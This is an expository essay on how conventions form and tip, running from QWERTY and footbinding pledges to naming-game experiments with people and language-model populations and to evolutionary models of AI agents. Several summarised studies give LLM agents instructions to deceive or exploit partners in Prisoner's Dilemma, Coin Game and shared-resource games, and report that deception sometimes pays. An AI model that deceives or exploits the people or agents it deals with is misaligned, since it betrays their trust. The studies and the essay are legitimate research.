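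Whether keeping QWERTY was a mistake depends on how much faster the alternative is. A typist who loses four weeks of output while relearning makes it up in ten weeks if the new layout is 40% faster, but needs 80 weeks if it is 5% faster. If the advantage is only 5%, staying with QWERTY could be sensible even if everyone could switch together. The case is therefore good evidence that early events can determine which standard people adopt, but it does little to show that a market can get stuck with a much worse one.

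The assumption that people look only at the past also fits standards poorly. As David points out, a system can win just because buyers expect it to. A model in which people respond to current shares would then put the tipping point in the wrong place. Sometimes there is also no large population of decision-makers. In an example from Young, New South Wales and Victoria built their railways to different gauges, which interrupted every train journey between Sydney and Melbourne until 1962. The two state governments could negotiate a solution, which travellers could not bring about by adapting.

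### Footbinding and the pledge

For centuries, Chinese families bent young girls' toes under the sole and bandaged their feet tightly for years, which left the feet about four inches long and crippled the girls. In 1835 the custom affected 50 to 80% of women, depending on the place. Families always justified it by saying that a daughter needed bound feet to marry well.

Mackie argues that footbinding was a coordination problem among families whose children married each other. No family could stop alone without harming its daughter's prospects, even if it hated the practice. Imperial bans in 1665 and 1847 had no effect. In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Other reformers copied the idea, and an association founded in Shanghai in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. In Tinghsien,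 a conservative rural area south of Peking, footbinding fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and to zero by 1919.

The stag hunt payoffs illustrate how a pledge to end footbinding can work, with natural feet as Stag and bound feet as Hare. If everyone binds, each family earns 2. If half of all families pledge, each pledging family earns $4\times\tfrac12=2$, the same as before, and any additional members make them better off. But a family acting alone does better to bind until two thirds of families have stopped. At one half, a family that broke its pledge would earn 2.5 instead of 2.

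Mackie writes that the temptation to break the pledge disappears at the first of these two numbers, but in his own diagram, as here, it lasts until the second. This makes it more important that families pledged in public, where breaking their word would have damaged their honour.

The reformers also campaigned to convince people that binding was harmful and that the rest of the world did without it. If the campaign lowers the payoff from binding by 1, the tipping point falls from two thirds to one third. The half of families who have already pledged then exceed the tipping point, so the rest follow.

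Mackie reports in a footnote that the anthropologist Hill Gates collected evidence against this account. The people in her survey almost never recalled hearing propaganda against footbinding. The custom was more common where girls could work with bound feet, such as by making textiles at home, and Gates argues that it declined as factory goods replaced what they made. Mackie answers that the reformers may have influenced villages indirectly, through the elite, and that families openly weighed a daughter's labour against her marriage.

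The speed of the change does not show what caused it. If families were coordinating, a slow fall in the value of home textiles could also have pushed them past a tipping point and ended the custom suddenly, even without pledges. Between 1899 and 1919, the reform movement, factory textiles and the Nationalist ban of 1912 could all have affected Tinghsien. A better test would compare villages that intermarried but did different work. If coordination mattered most, they should have abandoned the custom at about the same time.

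Young adds that bound feet signalled a family's status. A status symbol loses value when everyone has it, so that motive works against the second condition.

Mackie thinks the marriage market sustains female genital cutting in Africa in the same way it sustained footbinding in China, and he proposed pledges against it. In a 1980 survey of 110 Somali students, about 60% wanted to abolish the practice, yet 66% of the women and 50% of the men planned it for their own daughters. In 1998 Mackie learned that villagers in Senegal had invented the same kind of pledge without knowing of his article. Their success supports the idea that a pledge can work, though it is not evidence about why footbinding ended.

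### Experiments on leaving a worse convention

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, tested what gets a group to change its convention. They put 1,020 students into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each period, everyone met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, but one by one, at random times, their preferences changed to green. Partners who chose different colours each paid a penalty, which increased with the number of people in the group who had chosen the other colour.

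Let $b$ be the benefit of choosing the colour one prefers and $p$ the largest possible penalty. Once everyone prefers green, it becomes the better choice when the share choosing it passes

$$\tfrac12-\tfrac12\,\frac{b}{p}.$$

The experimenters set this tipping point at 43%, 30% or 23%, and in one condition participants chose the penalties themselves. They also kept the tipping point at 43% and tested five ways of helping groups change.

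| Condition | Tipping point | Groups that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information about preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller group | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for early switchers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
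| Faster feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |

If everyone simply chose the best reply to the last period, no group would ever have left blue. Andreoni and colleagues therefore assume that people look ahead. Someone who believes that switching now will bring the change forward by $n$ periods is willing to switch once the share choosing green reaches

$$\tfrac12-\tfrac12(1+n)\,\frac{b}{p}.$$

With a tipping point of 30%, $b/p$ is 0.4, and a person who expects to save two periods will go first. With a tipping point of 43%, $b/p$ is only 0.14, and she will go first only if she expects to save more than six. The model predicted that groups would change if the tipping point was below about 35% and otherwise stay as they were. This was correct for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four conditions.

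The poll left the payoffs as they were, but five of six groups changed after it, compared with none in the baseline. Like a pledge, it showed people that others also wanted to change, though it committed nobody to changing. Faster feedback seems to have discouraged people by quickly showing those who tried green that most others were still choosing blue.

Participants who could set the penalties made them too high to allow change. They were especially likely to raise the penalties after paying a large one themselves. Even in groups that did change, most of those who switched early would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue. Early switchers also tended to be more willing to take risks and to dislike conforming. A model in which everyone has the same payoffs and attitudes leaves out the people who start the change.

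### When a custom serves one side

In these experiments, everyone eventually preferred green. Footbinding may have been similar by the end, since Mackie argues that ordinary husbands gained nothing from having crippled wives. He believes emperors began the custom to control the many women at court, and that it spread because lower-ranking families copied it to marry their daughters upward. A pledge among families would not have persuaded an emperor who benefited from the practice to give it up.

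*Social Coordination and Social Change* (Young 1996) uses a model with rare mistakes to argue that one-sided rules should be fragile. In its example, a couple must agree on who owns their property. Sole ownership gives the owner a payoff of 5 and the other spouse 1, joint ownership gives each of them 3, and both get nothing if they disagree. If men own everything, women do better to insist on joint ownership once a quarter of men propose it by mistake. Ending joint ownership takes mistakes by three eighths of one sex, so joint ownership lasts in the long run.

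Yet Young notes that wives in eighteenth-century Britain were expected to hand control of their property to their husbands. He warns against taking the example too literally, and the model's assumptions suggest why it fails here. In the model, both spouses lose equally if they cannot agree, but a woman with few other ways to support herself had more to lose by staying single. Either side can also refuse a rule in the model, but English law gave a husband extensive rights over his wife's property once they married, so a wife who expected joint ownership could not get it by insisting.

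## How people and language models settle on a shared name

Historical records seldom show how a custom began, so researchers use a simple task in which they can watch a convention form and then try to overturn it. In the *naming game*, members of a group are paired at random, and each proposes a name for the same thing. They gain if the names match and lose if they don't. The reward is the same whichever name they match on, so this is a coordination game with as many possible conventions as there are names. Researchers first ran it with people and more recently with large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots.

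### How one name wins

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, describe the standard mathematical model of how a group settles on a shared name. Nobody knows any names at the start. Each time two people meet, one speaks and the other listens. The speaker says a random name she knows, or invents one if she knows none. If the listener knows it too, both forget all other names. Otherwise, he adds it to the names he knows.

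Suppose that only two names are left. Let $a$ be the share of people who know only the first, $b$ the share who know only the second, and $c$ the share who know both. When two people who know different single names meet, the listener learns the speaker's name, and on average both groups lose members equally fast. Two people who know both names are equally likely to settle on either. What makes the difference is a person with one name speaking to a person with both, because the listener then forgets the other name. The lead of the first name therefore changes at the rate

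$$\frac{d(a-b)}{dt}=c\,(a-b).$$

The more common name keeps spreading as long as some people know both names. The tipping point is an even split, as it is for which side of the road to drive on, and chance determines which name the population adopts.

### Experiments with people

In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) recruited people online and showed everyone in a group the same picture of a face. In each round, pairs of participants typed a name for the face at the same time. They each earned \$0.50 if their names matched and lost \$0.25 if they didn't, though nobody could go into debt. Afterwards they saw only each other's choices. Participants did not know how many people were playing and earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed.

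When anyone could meet anyone, groups of 24 always settled on one name. More than 60% of the group used it by round 12, and everyone did by rounds 20 to 22. Groups of 48 and a group of 96 also settled on one name, and the largest took about as long as the smallest. In a survey afterwards, all respondents from these groups knew the prevailing name, but none knew how many people used it. This supports Young's view that a convention can form without common knowledge.

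Groups did not settle on one name when each person could meet only four others, whether these were neighbours on a ring or people linked at random. Pairs on the ring matched more often at first, in some cases half the time by round 4. But local groups then formed around different names, and after 25 rounds pairs still matched less than 75% of the time. On average, only a third of the population used the most popular name.

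This seems to conflict with Ellison's finding that a convention spreads faster when people meet only their neighbours. Centola and Baronchelli point out that earlier work on networks mostly studied two conventions with different payoffs. Hare hunting spread around the ring because it was the better choice at a group's edge, but someone between two groups that use equally good names has no reason to prefer either.

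### How large a committed minority must be

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) used the same task to study how a group changes a name it has already adopted. They put 194 people into ten groups of 20 to 30. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers joined it as a committed minority, meaning that they used one alternative name in every round, whatever the others did.

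In five groups, the minority made up no more than 21% of the group, and on average only 6% of the other participants were using its name in the last round. In the other five, it made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the other participants adopted its name. Where it made up 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of them did. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate was enough to get the minority's name adopted.

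If people knew what everyone was doing and chose the best reply, a minority would have to be about half the population to change the convention. Centola and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to limited memory. In their model, people remember what their last $M$ partners did and choose the best reply to that, which here is the name most of those partners used. With $M$ between 9 and 13, this rule correctly predicts 80% of participants' choices.

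A simplified calculation shows why memory matters. Let $C$ be the committed share and $x$ the share of the whole population using the new name. Let $F(x)$ be the chance that most of a person's last $M$ partners used it, with a coin toss for ties. The population comes to rest when

$$x=C+(1-C)\,F(x).$$

With a memory of 12 and a minority of 20%, $x$ stops at about 21%. By chance, fewer than 2% of the uncommitted people have recently met enough of the minority to use its name, which is too few to win over many others. With a minority of 25%, $x$ keeps rising until everyone uses the minority's name, because each convert makes further converts more likely. The threshold is about 24.2%, close to the 24.3% that Centola and colleagues report for large populations. The threshold falls to about 16.5% with a memory of five and to 11% with a memory of three.

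Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% threshold is not universal. People with other reasons to keep the old convention would be somewhat harder to sway. The experiment does not support a threshold as low as 10%, which earlier simulations had suggested could be enough. The confederates also had no reason to care about failing to match. Ordinary people who used an unpopular name would lose money in most rounds, and some would probably give up.

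### Language models as players

Ashery and colleagues ran the game with 24 agents, all copies of the same LLM. Before each choice, an agent received a prompt with the rules, ten letters to choose from in random order, and a record of its last five rounds. It gained 100 points if its letter matched its partner's and lost 50 if it didn't. The researchers tested Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

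All four kinds of population settled on a single letter. Three did so by round 15, while populations of Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed. The prompt describes a game of 100 rounds with a single partner, "Player 2", and doesn't mention a population, although the partner changes from round to round.

Some letters won much more often than others, which the payoffs cannot explain. This may be because each agent prefers certain letters from the start. When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose A in their first round, and the population then settled on A. But populations also came to favor certain letters when agents' first choices had shown no preference, which the researchers call *collective bias*.

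### How a preference appears by the third round

Ashery and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 agents settle on a shared name when they have only two letters to choose from, Q and M. An agent with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not statistically different from half. After one round, an agent almost always kept its letter if it had matched its partner's and switched to its partner's letter if it had not. M's average share at this stage was 48.7%.

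The difference appears in the third round. The table shows how often an agent chose the letter its last partner had used, after the four most common kinds of history by then.

| First two rounds | Partner last used M | Partner last used Q |
|---|---|---|
| Two misses | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| A match, then a miss | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| A miss, then a match | 100% | 99.6% |
| Two matches | 99.9% | 98.9% |

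The two columns differ because agents follow a partner to M more readily than to Q, especially after two misses. Averaged over these histories, M's share rises to 56.3%. Agents then meet M more often, which gives them more reason to choose it, and all 40 populations ended up using M.

Instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, does not seem to be the only cause. The researchers repeated the test on a version of Llama 3.1 without this training, using two random character strings. One string made up 50.6% of first choices and 63.0% of second choices.

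The name "collective bias" can mislead, because every percentage in the table describes a single agent. Testing one copy of the model with different histories could reveal the asymmetry without running a population, but testing it with an empty history would not reveal it. The responses alone do not show which letter will win, because that also depends on how often each history occurs. In the second round, Q was still slightly ahead.

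### Overturning a letter

The researchers then started populations in which every agent's record contained only one letter, and added committed agents, who always chose the other letter. The table gives the number of committed agents needed to change the convention. M is the "favoured" letter because more populations settled on it when they started without a history.

| Model | Populations that settled on M | Agents | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
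|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 36 of 40 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 40 of 40 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 of 40 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

The required minority ranges from 2% to 67%, apart from the case in which no committed agents were needed. Differences in memory length explain little of this variation. The simplified calculation above gives a threshold of 11% for Llama 3 agents, which remembered three rounds in this test, and 16.5% for the others, which remembered five. Claude's results are fairly close to the calculated threshold in both directions, and Llama 3's result is also fairly close when the convention is M. Llama 2 agents need a much larger minority than calculated, whichever letter they start with.

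Claude's preference for M may also be due to chance. If both letters were equally likely to win, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 would occur about 8% of the time.

Populations of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q even when they contained no committed agents. The payoffs make all-Q just as strict an equilibrium as all-M, so the instability must come from how the agents respond to their histories. After two matches, an agent left Q about 1.1% of the time and M about 0.1%. Bergin and Lipman considered unequal mistake rates of this kind.

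### Did the models already know the game?

The naming game is well known, and the models' training data could include descriptions of it. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that this could produce the same results. An agent that had learned from its training data how such games end could converge with others without discovering anything through interaction.

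*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out that a model can recognise a game and still take its prompt literally. It also notes that the strength and direction of collective bias differ between models, which a shared memory of the literature would not explain. In the original study, Ashery and colleagues replaced the letters with random strings and reworded the prompt in two ways, and a bias still appeared.

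These checks make it unlikely that the models had memorised which name should win. Their habit of copying a partner after a miss could still come from training on text about similar games. That possibility matters for the claim that conventions emerge spontaneously among LLMs, but less for predicting what a group of these agents will do, since they behave the same way in either case.

### When memory slows agreement and when it speeds it up

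Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 agents on each of eight networks in which each agent had three neighbours. The agents were copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a memory of two, five or ten rounds, and they chose from ten letters. Each of the 432 runs lasted 1,600 meetings between pairs of neighbours.

Four of the networks were decentralised, with short paths between agents and few tight clusters. The other four, which the paper calls centralised, had longer paths and more clusters, some joined by a few bridging agents. A run counts as settled once the number of letters in use no longer rises noticeably above its final level, even if several letters remain.

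| | Decentralised networks | Centralised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings until settled, memory of 2 | 419 | 926 |
| Meetings until settled, memory of 10 | 615 | 190 |
| Final share of matches, memory of 2 | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| Final share of matches, memory of 10 | 85.2% | 89.1% |

Agents with longer memories settled on a letter more slowly in decentralised networks and faster in centralised ones. An agent in a cluster keeps seeing the same letter from the same few neighbours, and a longer memory makes the agent more likely to stay with that letter. Different clusters can then settle quickly on different letters. In a decentralised network, a longer memory holds more conflicting evidence, which keeps old letters in use.

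When a centralised network settled quickly, it had often split into groups that used different letters. More letters survived in centralised networks than in decentralised ones, and in both kinds more survived when agents had longer memories. Agents that linked separate parts of a network matched their partners less often than other agents, because their neighbours used different letters from one another. A designer who measured only how often pairs match could miss the split, since most meetings take place within a cluster.

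### What this means for the replicator dynamics

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also compared the agents' choices with two learning rules. Under belief-based learning, an agent chooses the letter its recent partners used most often. Under reward-based learning, it chooses the letter that has earned it the highest average payoff.

The two rules differ most clearly after partners choose different letters. Suppose an agent chose C in its first round and its partner chose D. Reward-based learning lowers the value of C but leaves the other nine letters equal, while belief-based learning favours D. The belief-based rule fitted the agents' choices better at every memory length, especially the shortest. Once neighbours had begun to agree, the rules made almost the same predictions.

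This affects which equation to use. Schlag derives the replicator dynamics from imitation, while Börgers and Sarin derive them from reinforcement. The LLM agents can see what others earn only in their own meetings, and reinforcement fits their choices less well. The agents are closer to the newcomers in Arigapudi and colleagues' model, who choose the best reply to a small sample. Centola and colleagues use the same kind of rule for people.

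When two names are equally good, agents meet at random and they treat the names alike, the replicator equation correctly predicts the direction of change, because the more common name spreads under both the equation and the agents' actual rule. The prediction is wrong when there is a committed minority. A name used by 25% of the population has a lower payoff than its rival, so under the replicator dynamics no uncommitted agent would adopt it in the long run. People in the experiment did adopt it, because some of them had recently met many of its users. The equation also does not account for agents who respond differently to M and Q when both have the same payoff.

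The comparison is limited because Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran full simulations with only one model. When they presented 240 of the same decisions to two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice in 95.4% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 94.2%. This suggests that the models respond alike to a given history, but small differences could still add up over a whole run, as they did with Q and M. Because all letters earn the same reward, the experiment also cannot show how agents would weigh a common convention against one with a higher reward.

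### When a program chooses the partners

In systems of many LLM agents, a program often decides which agents communicate. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (Saab and Abdallah, 2026) tests what happens when the program pairs agents according to their current preferences. Saab and Abdallah used small models that anyone can download, which let them measure how strongly an agent favoured each label.

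Pairing similar agents kept groups divided. Under this rule, populations of ten Qwen2.5-32B agents with some memory never agreed on a name, even briefly, in any of 126 runs, though every agent took part in every round. Under each of the other pairing rules, the agents reached agreement and kept it in all 18 comparable runs. Without a record of partners' choices, none of 45 randomly paired populations agreed by the end.

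Some populations reached agreement and then lost it. In 72 matched runs, populations of Qwen2.5-32B and of the smaller Qwen2.5-14B always reached agreement, but the larger model's populations lost it in 3 runs and the smaller model's in all 72. The smaller model gives great weight to the latest round. In separate tests, one recent exception outweighed four earlier rounds 68.6% of the time for the smaller model and 2.7% for the larger one. A belief-based rule that counts all remembered rounds equally would therefore describe the smaller model poorly.

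Mixing models can also prevent agreement. Populations made up only of the model Yi usually agreed. But when two Yi agents joined eight Qwen agents of various sizes, agreement never lasted, however the program paired them. When two agents of another small model, TinyLlama, replaced the Yi agents, random pairing led to stable agreement in all three runs. In a different mixture, Yi agents adopted another model's label in at most 3% of opportunities. The experiments of Ashery and colleagues and of Mehdizadeh and Hilbert could not have shown this effect because every agent was a copy of the same model.

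Agents can also agree on a wrong answer. When the labels were answers to 100 difficult test questions and agents were paired at random, all six settled on the same wrong answer in 28% of runs and on the correct one in 14%. Pairing similar agents lowered these figures to 18% and 8%.

### Whether matching choices show a convention

A convention requires agents to act on expectations about each other, and matching choices alone do not show that they do. The Llama 3 agents that settled on A are a doubtful case, since nearly all of them chose A before interacting with any other agent. The evidence is better for Llama 3.1 when it chose between Q and M, because its choice changes with the record of its partners' behaviour, as it would if it acted on expectations about them.

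Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, directly asked agents about their expectations. The researchers studied social norms, which they take to include beliefs about what people ought to do as well as what they do. Twelve agents played in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, an agent received 10 points and could put some of them into a shared pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each point returned only 0.4 points to the agent that contributed it, so unlike in the naming game, agents gained by letting others contribute.

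After each round, the agents reported what contribution they thought was typical and what they thought was acceptable. Their answers became more alike over time, though they agreed more on what was typical than on what was acceptable. In the following round, contributions tended to move towards both amounts. After the researchers disrupted the groups, expectations recovered faster than behaviour, which measuring contributions alone would not have shown.

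Questioning the agents also changed their behaviour. Average contributions were 0.6 to 1.4 points higher than in groups that were not questioned. Each agent saw its earlier answers when it next chose, so the answers may have helped create the pattern they were meant to explain. Keeping them out of later prompts would show whether they still predict what an agent does.

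## What evolutionary models show about AI agents

An evolutionary model needs a process that makes successful behaviour more common. For animals this is reproduction, and for people it is mostly imitation. AI agents have several substitutes, which differ in what passes from one agent to the next.

### What takes the place of reproduction

The most direct substitute for reproduction is adoption. If one company's AI agent gets better deals than another's, other companies may switch to the same model and similar instructions. Agents can also copy each other, as they did in the naming experiments. Training works within a single agent, by making rewarded responses more likely. Börgers and Sarin showed that a very simple learner of this kind follows the replicator equation, but training a language model to do one thing can also change how it does other things.

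*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) showed that selection can work on agents that know nothing about it. In the experiment, 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a differently worded system prompt (an agent's standing instructions), answered arithmetic problems. Every answer earned 100. When an agent's balance fell below zero, a new agent replaced it, with a reworded version of the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. The agents did not know how payment worked, got no feedback and remembered nothing.

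In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the other, wrong answers carried no fine, but agents paid 1 for each token (a word or part of a word) they produced. Over time they wrote about half as much, and accuracy fell to 10%. Claude solves such problems better when it writes out its working, so selection for short answers also favoured wrong ones.

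Rewording can also change prompts in a consistent direction. When the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, but with only ten runs, this could be chance. The replicator equation assumes exact copying, so it leaves out any such bias.

Scholars disagree about whether AI systems already evolve outside the laboratory. In 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned of the threat from AI that can evolve, and Maarten Boudry replied that today's systems are domesticated rather than feral. People do choose which agents to keep, as breeders choose animals, but the token market shows that buyers who select for one trait can get another that nobody wanted.

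### From measured payoffs to a prediction

In most studies that apply the replicator equation to AI agents, researchers first define a few types of agent, often by giving one model different instructions. They let each type play every type, including its own, and record type $i$'s average payoff against type $j$ as the entry $A_{ij}$ of a matrix $A$. If $x_j$ is the share of type $j$ and agents meet at random, type $i$ earns $u_i=\sum_j A_{ij}x_j$ on average. Researchers then put these payoffs into the replicator equation to calculate how the shares change.

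Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, used this method to study the effect of messages. Two copies of Google's Gemma 3 played 30 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. A computer reversed one choice in ten at random, so agents could not be sure a defection was deliberate. Each agent had a hidden persona. Neutral agents maximised their payoff, benevolent agents were told not to deceive or exploit, and deceptive agents were told to mislead. Each pairing played 15 games with messages and 15 without.

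The paper prints one matrix, which appears to come from the games with messages. Each entry is the payoff per round to the agent choosing the row.

| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| **Deceptive** | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| **Benevolent** | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Benevolent agents earn the most against every type, so under the replicator equation they take over from any starting mix. This is dominance rather than a convention, because the best type doesn't depend on what the other agents are. If most agents are neutral at first, the takeover lowers payoffs, since an all-neutral population earns 2.33 and an all-benevolent one earns 1.90. Benevolent agents kept their promises to cooperate, but they intended to cooperate in only about a third of rounds.

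In a neutral population, the benevolent agents' advantage is 0.01, too small to trust after 15 games. Tirapongprasert and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 2,000 random resamples of their data. With messages, the all-benevolent population was stable in 70% of resamples. Without messages, the all-neutral population was stable in 86% and the all-deceptive population in 26%.

Messages helped deceivers in a second game, where four agents shared a supply of apples and some had to stop harvesting to clean up pollution. A deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 per round with messages and 3.76 without. The victim of a lie can retaliate against only the liar in a pair, but agents that stop cleaning in the group also harm each other. A matrix measured in pairs therefore cannot predict which types succeed in larger groups.

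### Programs that read each other

Agents can make more credible promises if they must show each other their programs before play. In an *open-source game*, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. Suppose a program cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies earn 2 each. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and earns at most 1, so neither player gains by changing. Moshe Tennenholtz called this a *program equilibrium*. The program works like a secret handshake that defectors cannot fake, because copying it exactly means copying its cooperation too. But if one copy had a single extra space, the two programs would defect against each other. Later theorists designed programs that instead cooperate if they can prove certain statements about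 the other program.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models can read such programs. The models had to predict whether each of 239 programs would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, even when the programs had no comments or descriptive names.

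Copies of another model, Kimi K2, then wrote programs for a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and for the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take each other's coins. Each agent wrote ten programs and could study its opponent's previous program before writing the next. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

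Open programs do not guarantee that cooperative agents prevail. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoffs into the replicator equation, the pure payoff-maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, so the outcome depends on each type's starting share, as in a coordination game.

The programs used their opponent's code most in the first round. Programs in later rounds relied more on the history of play, although about 90% of them still responded to the opponent's previous program.

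### Hundreds of users choosing assistants

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) modelled adoption more directly. They asked small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to write strategies for three games, with instructions to be either selfish or concerned for the group, which produced 9,216 programs. In the simulation, 512 users each had an assistant that ran one of these programs.

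After each round of games, every user compared payoffs with one other user and sometimes copied that user's choice of model and attitude. A user who switched received a new program of the chosen kind, because people usually can't see the code their assistant runs. Under the paper's formula, a user with the lowest possible payoff copied one with the highest 73% of the time, and a user copied another with an equal payoff half the time.

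The table shows the average state at the end of 100 simulations of 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the worst possible total payoff and 100% at the best.

| Game | Group size | Users with group-minded assistants | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| | 64 | 19% | 15% |

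Part of the difference in the public goods game comes from the payoffs. Each contribution of 1 doubles in value and is then divided equally, so a contributor gets back 0.50 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Chance also matters more in small groups. If half of all users have group-minded assistants, one in 16 groups of four consists entirely of these users and does well, so others copy its members. A group of 64 would almost never consist entirely of these users.

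*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that cooperation persisted under selection in a population of 12, and noted an apparent tension with the results of Willis and colleagues. The results may differ partly because the smaller study used a different game, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent can retaliate against the one partner who defected.

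### Dilemmas are not coordination games

Nearly all of these experiments use social dilemmas, in which an agent gains by exploiting others' cooperation, rather than coordination games, in which an agent loses by departing from the common practice. Their results on whether cooperation survives among AI agents are therefore weak evidence about which conventions those agents will adopt or how long they will keep them.

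The collective risk game is a partial exception. Everyone gains 2 if at least half the group contributes, and each agent that doesn't contribute keeps 1. An agent has no reason to contribute if nobody else does, but it gains by contributing if that would reach the threshold. A single round therefore has equilibria where nobody contributes and where just enough agents do, so an agent's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do, as it does with a convention.

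*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) uses a true coordination game, a stag hunt in which four language-model agents each broadcast one word before choosing. Stag pays 10 if all four hunt it and nothing otherwise, while Hare always pays 3. An agent should therefore hunt stag if it is at least 30% sure that all three others will. If the others each hunt stag independently with the same probability, that probability must be at least 67%. The replicator equation would put the tipping point at the same value, but language models may not behave as the equation assumes. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), which also uses a stag hunt, makes this point about evolutionary and learning theories in general.

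### Changing agents, payoff sizes and missing stakes

Each type in the payoff matrix is fixed, but a type can be a way of adapting, so the matrix can still represent language models that adapt to their partners. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents kept rewriting their programs while their instructions stayed the same, and the payoffs in the matrix average over that rewriting. The method fails if agents behave differently as the mix of types changes, because the payoffs then change too. Researchers would have to measure the payoffs again at several mixtures, and whenever developers release a new model.

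Multiplying every payoff by ten makes the replicator dynamics run ten times as fast but leaves their path unchanged. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models' behavior is also unaffected by payoff size. Five models played 10,000 games of a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in five languages, with payoffs from a hundredth to a thousand times the original size.

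Grok 4.20's cooperation ranged from 27% to 91% across these sizes, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed between 37% and 45%. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more if their prompt called them selfish than if it called them cooperative.

The equation can still describe selection correctly, because changing the numbers in the prompt changes how the agents play, and therefore the payoff matrix that researchers put into the equation. They should measure payoffs with the numbers and language that the agents will encounter in use. This does not remove the problem in small populations. Han and colleagues point out that if users copy each other more readily when the payoff gap is larger, as in the simulations of Willis and colleagues, larger payoffs also make selection stronger relative to chance.

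In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) object that language models have no stake in the payoffs. They argue that a model that has learned to predict text can describe cooperation but has never had interests that could conflict with anyone else's. In one part of their experiment, agents drew supplies from a shared stock and had to average at least 13.75 units per period to stay solvent. They could take up to 36, yet 22% to 32% of the agents went bankrupt, depending on the model.

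Downes and colleagues concede that their experiment contained no real dilemma, because taking more harmed nobody else. It therefore cannot show how agents would behave if their interests conflicted. In the study by Pilgrim and colleagues, the agents did not know there were payoffs, but selection still changed the population because it depends on what agents earn, regardless of what they want.

The objection is even weaker for conventions. Downes and colleagues themselves say that a predictor without interests can reproduce conventions, since agents only need to respond to what others do. A stake matters more in models like Hwang and colleagues', where people break an unequal convention because they hope to gain from a different one.

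### Partners who have never met

Agents that learn together can settle on a convention that outsiders do not share. Suppose two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Matching on any of nine levers scores 1 point, and matching on the tenth scores 0.9. In *self-play*, an agent trains with copies of itself, and the copies soon agree on one of the nine better levers. But agents from separate training runs have probably settled on different ones. If each of the nine is equally likely, they match one time in nine and score about 0.11 on average. Each training run has reached a strict equilibrium, like countries that drive on different sides of the road.

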